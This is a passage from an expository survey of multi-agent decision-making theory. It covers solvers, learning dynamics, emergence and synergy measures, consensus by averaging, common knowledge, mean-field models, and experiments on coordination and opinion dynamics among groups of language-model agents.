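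The algorithm treats the agents' common information, meaning what all of them know, as the state of a new, fully observed game. At each step it chooses a *prescription* for each agent, a rule that maps the agent's private information to an action. The prescriptions depend only on common information, so the algorithm can again work backwards from the last step. This works only if the agents' past policies don't affect what the common information implies about the state and the private information. The common information also grows at every step, and keeping all of it would again take exponential time. Under the observability condition, old observations soon add little information about the state beyond what recent ones provide, so the algorithm can discard them with only a small error.

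The algorithm finds approximate Nash equilibria for teams and for two opponents, but only correlated or coarse correlated equilibria in other games. For a team, a Nash equilibrium can be worse than the optimum, and Liu and Zhang need extra assumptions to find the optimum.

### What exact solvers can do

Worst-case results don't show that typical problems are hard. In the tiger problem with a horizon of 10, each agent has 3¹⁰²³ deterministic plans, so there are about 10⁹⁷⁶ joint plans. *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* reports that an exact solver found the best one in 271 seconds. Such solvers merge histories that are equivalent for planning, such as "left, then right" and "right, then left" while both agents are still listening. They also use optimistic estimates to decide which partial plans to extend first, and stop when no unfinished plan could beat the best complete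 one.

The times still rise steeply, from 1 second for horizon 8 to 6 for horizon 9 and 271 for horizon 10. In the box-pushing problem, the same solver ran out of its 16 gigabytes of memory at horizon 5. When the agents in the tiger problem could share information, either always or only when both listened, a related solver needed less than a second for each of the three horizons. But partial sharing can make planning slower. For the Mars rovers at horizon 6, planning took 4 seconds without links, 3 with constant contact and 143 with links only at the survey sites.

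Two-player games with opposed interests need different methods, because a solver can't treat the later steps as a separate problem. *HSVI Can Solve Zero-Sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Delage, Dibangoye and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a coin game. One player secretly chooses heads or tails, then the other chooses, and the second player wins if the choices differ. If the first player randomises evenly, every choice at the second step does equally well, so a solver that looked only at that step might settle on "always heads". The first player could then win every time by choosing heads.

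Delage and colleagues avoid this with a solver that tracks the probability of every combination of the two players' histories and narrows the gap between an upper and a lower bound on the game's value. They prove that, in finite time, the solver gets as close to an equilibrium as required. Other methods, which repeatedly adjust policies to reduce regret over past choices, have beaten top human players at two-player no-limit poker.

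### Do learning agents reach an equilibrium?

*An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) proves that no learning rule of a certain kind always leads players to a Nash equilibrium. This counts against a common defence of the equilibrium, that players will reach it eventually even if nobody can compute it in advance. The rules are deterministic and continuous, and map the players' current mixed policies to their next ones. Players who start at an equilibrium must stay there. A rule counts as convergent only if there is also a continuous quantity that falls whenever the players are not at an equilibrium and is constant on each connected set of equilibria.

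They found a game for which no such rule exists. In each cell, the row player's payoff comes first:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Centre** | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

The equilibria form a closed loop from Top-Left to Top-Right, Centre-Right, Centre-Middle, Bottom-Middle, Bottom-Left and back to Top-Left. Every mixture between neighbouring points on the loop is also an equilibrium. The space of all pairs of mixed policies has no hole, but a convergent rule would gradually shrink it into a narrow band around the loop, which has one. This is topologically impossible, just as nobody can press a solid ball of clay into a ring without piercing it.

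Learning agents can still reach equilibrium. The loop exists only because many payoffs are exactly tied. In games without such ties, players can converge by picking one equilibrium and moving straight towards it, as Milionis and colleagues describe. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras point out in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) that the same method also brings players to an equilibrium from every starting point in the game above. It fails only the stricter test, because some paths pass from one point of the loop to another and the measure of progress can't fall along them.

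This rule requires players to know an equilibrium before they can move towards it, and computing one is believed to be intractable even in two-player games. Biggar and colleagues therefore conjecture that the real obstacle is computational, and that no rule can both converge in every game and have steps that are quick to compute unless finding a Nash equilibrium is easy. The conjecture covers even rules that take exponentially many steps, which makes it hard to prove. Biggar and colleagues show that the rule above can't have quick steps unless equilibria are easy to find, and that another family of convergent rules is intractable under a similar assumption. The general conjecture remains open.

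Accepting approximate equilibria doesn't fully avoid the problem. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) extends the impossibility to a range of games near the one above, including games without ties. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the result covers equilibria in which a player could still gain up to about 0.09 by deviating. But the 2023 paper notes that this result needs a stronger assumption, that players stay put at every approximate equilibrium, even though a player who can still gain a little has a reason to move. Neither result applies to random rules. Players who keep jumping to random policies will eventually come close to an equilibrium, though this may take exponentially long.

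Most agents in a POSG don't know one another's rewards, and earlier results by Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell are closer to that situation. According to Milionis and colleagues, Hart and Mas-Colell showed that learning rules in which each player knows only its own payoffs can fail even when a game has just one equilibrium. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) discusses a related result that no simple rule leads players to an equilibrium in which no player randomises in every game that has one, even if games with exact ties are excluded.

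Learning rules that minimise regret offer a weaker guarantee. The players' average behaviour over time approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, but their policies may cycle or even change chaotically from one step to the next. A modeller may therefore be able to predict how often the nodes on the channel will collide in the long run, but not whether they will collide at step 1,000.

Papadimitriou and Piliouras propose replacing equilibrium as the prediction with the *chain recurrent set* of a game and a learning rule. This set contains every point to which the learning process can return if arbitrarily small errors are allowed along the way. It includes cycles as well as equilibria. Because the set depends on how the agents learn, two groups with the same tuple can have different predictions.

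## What does it mean to call group behaviour emergent?

The tuple, the message rules and the joint policy together determine the probability of every pattern in the trajectories. For example, three unlinked observers who trust their observations all pick the same thing with probability 0.52. It is therefore odd to call a pattern in such a model emergent, as if the group had added something new. Researchers use the word in several senses, and a pattern can be emergent in one sense but not in another.

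### Strong and weak emergence

Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, calls a phenomenon strongly emergent if nobody could deduce the truths about it, even in principle, from the truths about its parts. He thinks consciousness is the only clear case. A tuple with policies can't represent strongly emergent behaviour, because any pattern of behaviour is a set of trajectories whose probability follows from the model. Chalmers also considers a milder possibility in which special laws apply only when the parts form certain configurations. A modeller can write such a law into the transition rule T, which already depends on the whole state and the joint action. For instance, T can specify that a door opens only if all ten agents push at once.

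*Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) calls a large-scale state *weakly emergent* if it is determined by the rules for the parts and the external conditions, but can be derived from them only by simulation, applying the rules step by step. Random events count as external conditions, so the definition also covers systems that involve chance.

Bedau's simplest example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive at the previous step, and a living cell dies unless two or three were. One pattern of five living cells, the R pentomino, grows irregularly and throws off moving shapes called gliders. After 1,103 steps it settles in a region of 51 by 109 cells. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find out that it stops growing is to run it. No shortcut can work for every starting pattern, because some patterns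 act as general-purpose computers, and no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary computation will ever stop.

By this standard, the observers' 0.52 is not emergent, since a short multiplication gives it. Neither is the price of 20 that the three sellers maintain by threatening to charge 10 forever, since it follows in one line from their policies. Groups of language models are better candidates, because nobody has a formula that predicts what ten of them will write to one another. But Bedau's definition requires that no shortcut exists, not just that nobody has found one. Bedau admits that there is usually no proof of this, but argues that the claim can still have good empirical support.

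The definition is also broad. Bedau accepts that even a knife's ability to slice bread might qualify, and that most weakly emergent states are uninteresting. Berenstain, in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, adds the condition that the large-scale states must be compressible, meaning that some description of them is shorter than a full list. Prices that change without any pattern would then not qualify, even if only a simulation could produce them, but prices that rise and fall in a regular cycle still could.

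### What tests of single agents miss

Huang and colleagues use a more practical definition. They call a risk emergent if it arises from interaction between agents and nobody can predict it from any single agent in isolation. This matters when deciding whether it is enough to test the agents one at a time.

Testing each of the three sellers alone in the market doesn't show how they will behave together. A seller that would undercut any rival charges 20 when alone, because it has no rival to undercut. A seller that charges 20 until another seller deviates also charges 20 when alone. The two behave differently only when other sellers are present.

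But the definition leaves open what the tester may examine. Someone who can read a seller's policy, and knows that the other two follow the same one, can predict the high price. A tester could also learn a lot about a single seller by giving it scripted rivals that sometimes hold their price and sometimes cut it. Huang and colleagues don't turn the definition into a measurement. In their pricing test, where a unit costs 10, they look for prices that rise over ten rounds or sale prices that stay at 15 or above. This detects high prices but doesn't measure how well tests of single agents would have predicted them.

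### The parity example

Information theory makes "predict" exact. The *mutual information* between X and Y is the average number of bits by which learning X reduces uncertainty about Y:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))].

It is 0 if X and Y are independent, and 1 if X reveals the result of a fair coin toss Y.

Suppose agents 1 and 2 each choose a fair random bit and send it to agent 3. Agent 3 plays their parity, which is 0 if the bits match and 1 if they differ. There are four possible outcomes:

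| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |

In any two of the agents' columns, each of the four combinations appears exactly once, so every pair of actions is independent and shares 0 bits. But the actions of agents 1 and 2 together determine agent 3's action, so I(X₁, X₂; X₃) = 1 bit. Someone who studied the agents only two at a time would miss this dependence.

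*Partial information decomposition* splits the information that two sources give about a target Y into four parts:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic.

Either source alone gives the redundant information, but only the two together give the synergistic information, or *synergy*. The information X₁ gives alone, I(X₁; Y), is the redundant part plus the part unique to X₁, and the same holds for X₂. In the parity example, each source alone gives 0 bits, so the whole bit is synergistic. If agent 3 copied agent 1 instead, the bit would be unique to agent 1. If all three agents repeated the same coin toss, the bit would be redundant.

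In *Reconciling emergences* (2020), Rosas, Mediano and colleagues use this idea to define emergence over time. A feature of the whole system is *causally emergent* if it gives information about the system's future that no part gives on its own. They prove that a system has such a feature exactly when its parts have synergistic information about its future. "Causal" here need only mean that one thing helps to predict another.

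The parity example can run for many steps if agent 3 remembers the parity of all three agents' last bits. It then chooses its bit to keep that parity the same, but gets it wrong on one step in ten. Each agent's bits still look like tosses of a fair coin, and even knowing all the current bits doesn't help predict any one agent's next bit. But the group's parity predicts its next value with 90% accuracy, which amounts to 0.53 bits of information. Rosas and colleagues call this *causal decoupling*, because the group property predicts its own future without predicting what any individual will do.

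Not everyone would call this emergence. Chalmers remarks that a parity gate has properties that none of its parts has, and that this is "surely not what we mean", because they follow so obviously from the parts. Bedau's definition excludes the example for a similar reason. Rosas and colleagues reply in advance that their theory concerns prediction, not explanation. Three cases show how far the definitions come apart:

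| Pattern | Does deriving it require simulation? | Would tests of each agent alone miss it? | Is there synergy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 3 plays the parity of two random bits | no | yes | yes, 1 bit |
| Three sellers charge 20 at every step | no | yes | no, because the price never varies |
| Nine agents copy a leader whose actions follow a complicated Game of Life pattern | yes, as far as anyone knows | no, the leader shows it alone | no, because all ten act alike |

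The sellers pose the biggest problem for the information measures. Their collusion is the kind of behaviour that Huang and colleagues call an emergent risk, but it scores zero because a constant carries no information. A low score is therefore not evidence that a group is safe.

### Estimating synergy from trajectories

A researcher who doesn't know the agents' policies has to estimate these quantities by counting how often things happen in recorded runs. The number of terms in a full decomposition grows extremely fast with the number of sources, so it is impractical for a group of ten. Rosas and colleagues offer a cheaper test. The researcher chooses a feature V of the whole group, such as the parity, and calculates

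Ψ = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁),

where Xₖ,ₜ is what agent k does at step t. If the true value of Ψ is positive, V is causally emergent. For the group that preserves its parity, Ψ is 0.53.

A negative Ψ is inconclusive, because the formula subtracts redundant information once for every agent that has it. Suppose ten agents all hold the same random bit and never change it. The group's bit gives 1 bit of information about its own future, and each agent's bit gives that same information, so Ψ is 1 − 10 = −9. In a simulated flock of ten birds, Rosas and colleagues took V to be the flock's centre and found a positive Ψ only when the birds avoided one another moderately. The centre moved unpredictably when avoidance was strong. When the birds didn't avoid one another at all, the centre was easy to predict, but individual birds provided so much of the information that the test couldn't detect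 emergence.

Short runs also bias estimates of mutual information upward. If we toss two independent coins twice each and estimate their mutual information from the results, the estimate is 1 bit when both coins change between tosses, which happens with probability 1/4, and 0 otherwise. The average estimate is therefore 0.25 bits, although the true value is 0. The bias shrinks with more data and grows with the number of possible values. Researchers usually correct for it by repeatedly shuffling the data to destroy the relation they are looking for, recalculating the estimate each time, and subtracting the typical shuffled estimate from the original.

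### Ten language models guess a number

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) applies such tests to groups of ten agents running GPT-4.1. In each round, every agent guesses a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group succeeds if the guesses add up to a hidden target. The agents can't send messages, don't see one another's guesses and don't know how many agents there are. After each round they learn only whether the sum was too high or too low. If all ten run the same binary search, their sum is always a multiple of ten, so they tend to swing between too high and too low. To hit most targets, some agents have to guess differently from others.

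Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts. The first explained the game and recommended binary search. The second also gave each agent a persona with a name, an occupation and a personality. The third kept the personas and added an instruction to think about what the other agents might guess and to complement it.

Riedl took each agent's guess minus an equal share of the target, and used the group's total error as V. To limit the bias, he sorted each variable into two bins, high and low, and added half a count to every combination of values. In one shuffle he reordered the rounds in short blocks, and in another he swapped guesses among the agents within each round to erase any lasting roles. He also built a control by removing from the data the behaviour that naive agents would show if each ran a fixed binary search.

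The results for Ψ depend heavily on pooling. Only about 3.5% of the groups passed the test individually at the 5% level, which is fewer than expected by chance. But a test that combined the results of all 600 groups gave a p-value (the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no effect) below 10⁻¹⁶. After correction for bias and for trends over time, the scores were above zero with each prompt, with an overall median of about 0.07 bits. This is a small effect, since group error in two bins carries about 1 bit. It is detectable across many groups, but the results don't show which groups have it.

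Riedl also measured the synergy between two agents' current guesses about their joint next guesses, and took the median over all pairs in a group. About 32% of groups passed this test individually. Since two bins might create artificial synergy, he repeated it with three, and the answer then depended on the control:

| What the analysis removed | Plain prompt | Personas | Personas and "think about others" |
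|---|---|---|---|
| A straight-line trend over time | p = 0.0004 | p = 0.000003 | p = 0.99 |
| The behaviour of naive agents | p > 0.99 | p = 0.90 | p = 0.025 |

Riedl gives more weight to the naive-agent control because it removes what agents would do if each only followed the feedback. He attributes the value of 0.99 to sparse data. Favouring this control is reasonable, but a reader who preferred the other one would reach the opposite conclusion about all three prompts.

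The prompts differed most clearly in how much information the guesses of three agents together gave about the group's next error. The amount was significant when agents were told to think about others, and about zero with the other prompts. But the third agent added almost nothing to the best pair. Riedl concludes that these groups settle down because pairs of agents align with the common feedback, rather than because of any structure that needs three agents.

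Riedl then ran 100 groups per prompt with each of four other models. Groups of Llama 3.1 8B mostly failed the game, and their pooled test for Ψ showed no emergence. Groups of Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in 60% to 75% of runs, depending on the prompt, but their pooled test was not significant either (p = 0.66). The Gemini groups' bias-corrected scores were above zero with both persona prompts, so even two tests of the same quantity can give different results.

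### Choices behind a score

Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, propose calling behaviour emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task. They report no new experiment with groups. Much of their advice is about choosing the parts, the target, the time between measurements and the measure of redundancy, which a researcher has to do first because the theory doesn't specify them.

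The amount of synergy depends on the measure, even in tiny examples. If agent 3 plays 1 only when both bits it receives are 1, the two bits together give 0.81 bits of information about its action, and each alone gives 0.31. These numbers don't determine the synergy, because the decomposition has four unknowns and only three equations. A common rule sets the redundancy equal to the smaller of the two individual amounts, which makes the synergy 0.81 − 0.31 = 0.50 bits. Under this rule two independent coins can be redundant, which some may find hard to accept. Riedl and Rosas also calculate synergy as the most that someone could reveal about agent 3's action without revealing anything about either bit alone. This gives 0.31 bits for the same agents and policies.

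Grouping variables can remove synergy entirely. In the parity example, if we treat agents 1 and 2 as one unit, that unit alone predicts agent 3 perfectly. Rosas and colleagues therefore define emergence only relative to a given division into parts. Other measures of emergence use different probabilities. According to Rosas and colleagues, the measure by Erik Hoel and colleagues considers every transition a system could make, including some it never makes in practice.

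A shared input can also look like coordination. Suppose nobody sends any messages, and the environment draws two random bits, shows one each to agents 1 and 2, and shows their parity to agent 3. If each agent plays what it sees, the table of outcomes is the same as before, with the same 1 bit of synergy. Observing the actions alone cannot distinguish the two systems, but an experimenter can do so by overriding agent 1's bit, which changes agent 3's action if agent 1 sends it the bit but not if both read from the environment. In Riedl's game every agent gets the same feedback, which is why the naive-agent control is so important. He also assigned the prompts himself, so differences in results between prompts are at least effects of the prompts.

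A high score also doesn't show that the agents share a goal, since rewards don't appear in any of these formulas. Suppose agent 1 wins if its bit matches agent 2's, agent 2 wins if the bits differ, and agent 3 announces the winner by playing 0 or 1. Agents 1 and 2 have exactly opposed interests, and each does best to choose at random. The three agents' actions again produce the four rows of the parity table and 1 bit of synergy.

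To connect synergy with a goal, a researcher has to include the outcome in the analysis. In Riedl's main experiment, the three prompts led to similar success rates. Neither synergy nor redundancy in the first ten rounds predicted success by itself, but groups that had more of both were more likely to find the number.

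## What can be proved about a group from its local rules and its graph?

For some groups, a modeller can prove in advance what will happen, or what can't happen, without working out anyone's best policy. These proofs start from each agent's update rule, the graph, and how reliable the graph's links are, whereas measuring synergy requires records of what a group has already done.

### Agreement by averaging

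Suppose three agents each hold a number, such as a temperature estimate. At odd steps, agents 1 and 2 can talk, and both adopt the average of their numbers. At even steps, agents 2 and 3 do the same.

| Step | Who averages | Values afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| start | – | 0, 0, 1 |
| 1 | 1 and 2 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 2 | 2 and 3 | 0, 1/2, 1/2 |
| 3 | 1 and 2 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 |
| 4 | 2 and 3 | 1/4, 3/8, 3/8 |
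| 5 | 1 and 2 | 5/16, 5/16, 3/8 |
| 6 | 2 and 3 | 5/16, 11/32, 11/32 |

Averaging two numbers leaves their sum unchanged, so the only value all three agents can end up sharing is 1/3. After steps 2, 4 and 6, agent 1 is 1/3, 1/12 and 1/48 away from that value, so each two-step cycle divides the distance by four. The agents converge even though the graph doesn't connect all three of them at any single step.

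The graphs from a stretch of steps are *jointly connected* if laying them on top of one another gives a graph with a path between every two agents. In *Coordination of Groups of Mobile Autonomous Agents Using Nearest Neighbor Rules*, Jadbabaie, Lin and Morse (2003) proved that agents who keep averaging with their current neighbours converge to a common value if time divides into consecutive stretches of bounded length, each of them jointly connected. They wanted to explain a simulation by Vicsek and colleagues in which particles move at the same speed, each keeps turning to the average heading of itself and the particles near it, and eventually all of them move the same way.

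The particles' movements determine which of them are near each other, but the proof doesn't use this. It holds for every sequence of graphs that meets the condition, so it doesn't show that a particular flock will stay close enough together to meet it. The proof also treats headings as ordinary numbers, so two particles heading 1° and 359° would both turn to 180°, almost opposite to their original directions.

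The condition suffices because it closes the gap between the group's highest and lowest values. An average lies between the smallest and largest of its inputs, so the highest value can't rise and the lowest can't fall. Joint connectedness ensures that in each stretch every agent's starting value reaches at least one new agent, until it has reached them all along time-respecting paths. In the example, after two cycles each of the three starting values has a weight of at least 1/4 in every agent's number. No agent's number can then be above 3/4 of the old maximum plus 1/4 of the old minimum, or below 1/4 of the old maximum plus 3/4 of the old minimum. The gap has therefore at least halved, and in this case it has fallen from 1 to 1/8. The gap at least halves again in every later pair of cycles, so it tends to zero.

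*Time-dependent unidirectional communication in multi-agent systems*, an early version of Moreau's *Stability of multiagent systems with time-dependent communication links* (2005), extends the result to one-way links. The result then holds if, over every time interval of some fixed length, the combined graph has paths from at least one agent to all the others. Instead of taking a weighted average, an agent can use any continuous rule that moves it strictly inside the range spanned by its own value and its neighbours' values, by an amount that doesn't shrink towards zero over time.

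With one-way links, the fixed length is essential. Suppose agents 1 and 3 start at 0 and 1, with agent 2 somewhere between them. Agent 2 listens to agent 1 for two steps, moving halfway towards it each time, and then agent 1 listens to agent 2 once and moves halfway. Agent 2 then does the same with agent 3. In every later round, agent 2 listens for one step longer. Agent 2 is so close by the time agent 1 listens that agent 1 moves at most 1/8 in the first round, 1/16 in the next, and 1/4 in total. The same is true of agent 3, so agents 1 and 3 always stay at least 1/2 apart, even though every link keeps reopening. All three would agree if agent 2 never listened to agent 1, so more communication can destroy convergence, as Moreau points out. If all links are two-way, the agents converge even if the stretches grow without limit.

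The graph can also affect which value the agents agree on. If both links are open at every step and each agent takes the plain average of everything it sees, the starting values (0, 0, 1) lead to 2/7 instead of the exact average, 1/3. Agents 1 and 3 each give agent 2 a weight of 1/2, but agent 2 gives each of them 1/3, so agent 2's starting value counts for more. To reach the exact average, agents need *balanced* links, with as much weight going out of each agent as comes in. In *Consensus problems in networks of agents with switching topology and time-delays*, Olfati-Saber and Murray (2004) emphasise this condition and relate the speed of agreement to how well connected the graph is.

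### Agents who never update

If agent 3 keeps the value 1 whatever it receives, while the others follow the original schedule, the values after each cycle are (0, 1/2, 1), (1/4, 5/8, 1), (7/16, 23/32, 1) and so on, tending to (1, 1, 1). Jadbabaie and colleagues prove more generally that if one agent keeps a fixed heading, the headings of all the others converge to it, provided that in each successive stretch of time every other agent has a path to that agent, directly or through others.

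If the true temperature is 0, all three members of this group end up agreeing on a wrong value, although two of them started with the right one. These theorems don't involve a true value, so agreement reached by averaging is not evidence of accuracy.

Two stubborn agents with different values prevent agreement. If agent 1 stays at 0 and agent 3 at 1, agent 2 ends up swinging between 1/3 and 2/3. Agents can also be partly stubborn. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) uses as a baseline, each agent mixes the result of averaging with its starting value. If two agents start at 0 and 1, and each gives half the weight to their current average and half to its starting value, they settle at 1/4 and 3/4.

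A strategic agent may have good reason to be stubborn. If agent 3 wants the group to end up near its own number, it can move the result from 1/3 to 1 by refusing to update. If every agent reasons this way, no agent updates. The theorems are therefore most useful when a designer writes the update rule, as with sensors or robots.

Averaging can also be part of a larger policy. In one Dec-POMDP, agents average their beliefs about the hidden state with their neighbours' while receiving new observations, so the beliefs they agree on can also be accurate. Zhaikhan and colleagues prove that these agents can learn to do nearly as well as if they saw the state, assuming that the state changes slowly, the graph always connects all the agents, and the averaging weights are balanced.

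### Do language models average?

In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) had 20 agents running Gemini 2.0 Flash discuss topics such as Bitcoin and veganism for 80 rounds on a fixed graph. Each agent's prompt specified how much weight to give its own previous opinion, and a separate model scored every response on a scale from "against" to "for".

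With fixed weights, averaging theory predicts that disagreement halves every ln 2 / (−ln |λ₂|) rounds, where λ₂ is the second-largest eigenvalue of the weight matrix. The observed halving times matched this closely, but the theory's predictions of the final opinions ("for", "neutral" or "against") were right 32% of the time, about as often as a random guess. On Bitcoin, groups that started mostly in favour could end up against.

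Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, tested the update rule in eight models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. Each model was given its own earlier estimate of the probability that a claim was true, along with another agent's estimate, and produced a new one. Depending on the model, between 22% and 68% of the new estimates fell outside the range of the two old ones. Some of this is drift that occurs even when a model receives no estimate from another agent. Counting only updates that went against the drift, the figures are 4% to 38%. When the two estimates were at least 0.3 apart, the models moved away from the other agent's estimate in 5% to 24% of cases. The gap between the highest and lowest values can therefore grow, which undermines the first step of the proof.

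The claim in Dhayalkar's title is less well supported. In simulations of 10,000 agents, a standard measure of connectivity explained almost none of the variation in the final average, but averaging theory uses that measure to predict how fast opinions converge, not their final value. If starting opinions are assigned at random on a large graph, the theory also predicts nearly the same final value for every graph. A more serious conflict with the theory is that the final value depended mainly on each model's own drift and on how the messages were worded. In groups of 12 real agents, changing the graph shifted the final belief in false claims by at most 0.11, while changing the model shifted it by up to 0.82.

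Stubborn agents also had less influence than the theory predicts. Fixing 10% of the simulated agents at 0.95 moved the final average by at most 0.15 after 30 rounds. If the other agents had averaged their values with those of random partners, they would have moved about 79% of the way to 0.95 in that time.

Other models behave differently. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) reports that DeepSeek V3 agents followed the averaging rule almost perfectly, while Mistral Large agents deviated from it. Averaging models also assume that an agent carries its opinion from round to round, but the agents tested in *BOUNDARY_SYNC* (2026) seemed to respond only to the current prompt. All these language models are small or old by late-2026 standards. A modeller who wants to use the theorems has to measure the update rule for the specific model and prompt.

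### Messages that may be lost

Averaging brings agents into agreement gradually. When they have to act at the same moment, each needs to know what the others know. An agent *knows* a fact if the fact is true in every trajectory that fits its local history. A fact is *common knowledge* if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

Kovařík and colleagues give an everyday example of the difference. You know that your friend would happily pick you up from the airport, and your friend knows that you would be glad. But unless you have talked about it, you should probably still take a taxi. Their version of the POSG has a separate entry for public observations, which every agent receives and knows the others receive too.

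Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, show that messages can't create common knowledge if they may get lost. They start from a well-known puzzle in which two generals on opposite hills will win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone will lose. The generals can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture, and neither will attack unless some message gets through. General A sends "attack at dawn", and it arrives. A doesn't know that it arrived, so B sends a confirmation. Now B doesn't know whether the confirmation arrived, so A has to confirm that, and so on.

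No cleverer scheme helps. Assume for now that the generals don't randomise:

1. Suppose some pair of policies guarantees that the generals always attack together or not at all, and that they do attack in some trajectories. Pick the one with the fewest messages delivered before the attack.
2. At least one message arrives in it, because without any messages neither general attacks.
3. Now suppose that the last of these messages, and everything sent after it, had been lost. Its sender receives nothing more in either case, so it has the same local history and still attacks.
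4. Because the policies guarantee a joint attack, the other general attacks too.
5. The generals have now attacked with one fewer message delivered, which contradicts step 1.

Halpern and Moses's general theorem is that, if messages may be lost, a fact becomes common knowledge only if it would have become common knowledge without any messages. For example, agents with a shared clock can still have common knowledge that it is five o'clock. But a guaranteed joint attack requires common knowledge that both generals are attacking, and unreliable messages can't provide it.

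The generals may not reach common knowledge even if delivery is reliable. Suppose a message from A to B arrives either at once or after one second, and A can't tell which. A has to wait a second to be sure that B has it. B doesn't know when A sent it, so B has to wait longer to be sure that A is sure. Each further level of knowledge takes more time, so they never reach common knowledge. If they share a clock and A includes the sending time in the message, the message's arrival is common knowledge one second after that time.

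A POSG has such a clock built in, because all agents move through the steps together. A message on a reliable link therefore becomes common knowledge between its sender and receiver within a step, if both know how the link works. A shared clock is a strong assumption for agents on separate machines.

Weaker forms of coordination remain possible:

| What the agents can rely on | What they can guarantee |
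|---|---|
| Messages may be lost | no coordination, not even that the second general attacks eventually |
| Messages always arrive, but with no limit on the delay | if one agent acts, all act eventually |
| Messages reach everyone within ε seconds of one another | all act within ε seconds of one another |
| Messages arrive by a known deadline and all clocks agree | all act at the same moment |

The generals can also accept a small risk instead of requiring a guarantee. Suppose a joint attack earns 1, a lone attack earns −10 and staying put earns 0. Each messenger gets lost with probability 0.1, independently. General A always attacks, and general B attacks if at least one messenger arrives. With one messenger, the expected reward is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, so they should stay put. With two, it is 0.99 − 0.1 = 0.89, so this plan is better than staying put.

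The impossibility result doesn't depend on what agents want or how they reason, so it applies to strategic agents and language models too. Halpern and Moses prove it for deterministic policies and note that it extends to randomised ones. Agents that maximise expected reward can often do well without common knowledge, as in the example of the two messengers.

### Very large groups

For thousands of agents, a modeller can often replace the list of individual states with a distribution, the fraction of agents in each state. This is a *mean-field* model. Suppose every agent believes either the right or the wrong answer to a question. At each step, it asks three agents picked at random and adopts the majority's answer. If a fraction m of the group is right, the chance that at least two of the three are right is

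m′ = 3m² − 2m³.

In a very large group, this is also the fraction that will be right at the next step, so one equation can be used instead of tracking thousands of agents. If the fraction starts at 0.8, it rises to 0.896, 0.970 and then 0.997. If it starts at 0.4, it falls towards 0.

The approximation works because the agents follow the same rule, no agent has much influence, and their random choices are independent, so the deviations mostly cancel. With 10,000 agents, the fraction after the first step typically differs from 0.896 by about 0.003, and with 100 agents by about 0.03. Small deviations can still matter over a long run. If exactly half the group is right, the equation predicts that the fraction will stay at one half. In a real group of 10,000, random choices typically shift it by about 0.005 in one step, and each later step multiplies a small imbalance by about 1.5. After about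 a dozen steps, one side has a large majority, but the equation can't predict which side it will be.

Sparse graphs cause a different problem. In a ring, for example, each agent might adopt the majority view among itself and its two neighbours. If a random 80% start out right, 89.6% are right after one step, as before, but neighbours' answers are then no longer independent. Two adjacent wrong agents form a majority in each other's vote, so both stay wrong forever. About 7.2% of the agents start out wrong with a wrong neighbour (0.2 × 0.36), so at least that many stay wrong, however large the ring is. The mean-field equation predicts that only 0.3% are wrong after three steps.

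A single influential agent can also invalidate the equation. Suppose each agent asks two random agents and one celebrity, who is always wrong. An agent is right only if both random agents are right, so m′ = m², and the fraction of agents who are right falls from 0.8 to 0.64, 0.41 and 0.17 over three steps. If the celebrity is always right, the fraction rises from 0.8 to 0.96 in the first step. The modeller has to track the celebrity separately from the distribution.

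Strategic agents can fit a mean-field model too. In a *mean-field game*, each agent chooses its best policy against an expected distribution, and in equilibrium those policies produce that same distribution. Suppose N drivers choose between road A, which takes 10 + 20f minutes if a fraction f of them use it, and road B, which always takes 20. The mean-field equilibrium is f = 1/2. If each driver tosses a coin to choose a road, one driver can save an average of 5/N minutes by always taking B instead, because the driver's own car adds to the traffic on A. This saving is 2.5 minutes with two drivers and 0.03 seconds with 10,000, so the coin toss is nearly a Nash equilibrium in the large group.

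This approach can fail for groups of language models, even when the agents are thousands of copies of one model, because the copies may all be right or wrong together, like the three observers who looked through the same dirty window. The fraction that is right is then always 0 or 1, and adding more agents doesn't help. The modeller needs a separate distribution for each value of whatever the copies share.

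Formal verification aims to establish what happens in every run, whereas mean-field equations describe typical runs. For a ring of ten agents, a program can check all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 starting patterns, and would find that if right and wrong answers alternate around the ring, every agent switches its answer at every step for ever. A ring of 100 agents has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ patterns, too many to check one by one. The argument about pairs of wrong agents still holds for the larger ring, because it uses only the rule for one agent and its two neighbours. It wouldn't carry over to language models that merely tend to follow the majority, because a pair of wrong agents could correct itself by chance.

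## What do experiments with groups of AI agents find when one part of the model is changed?

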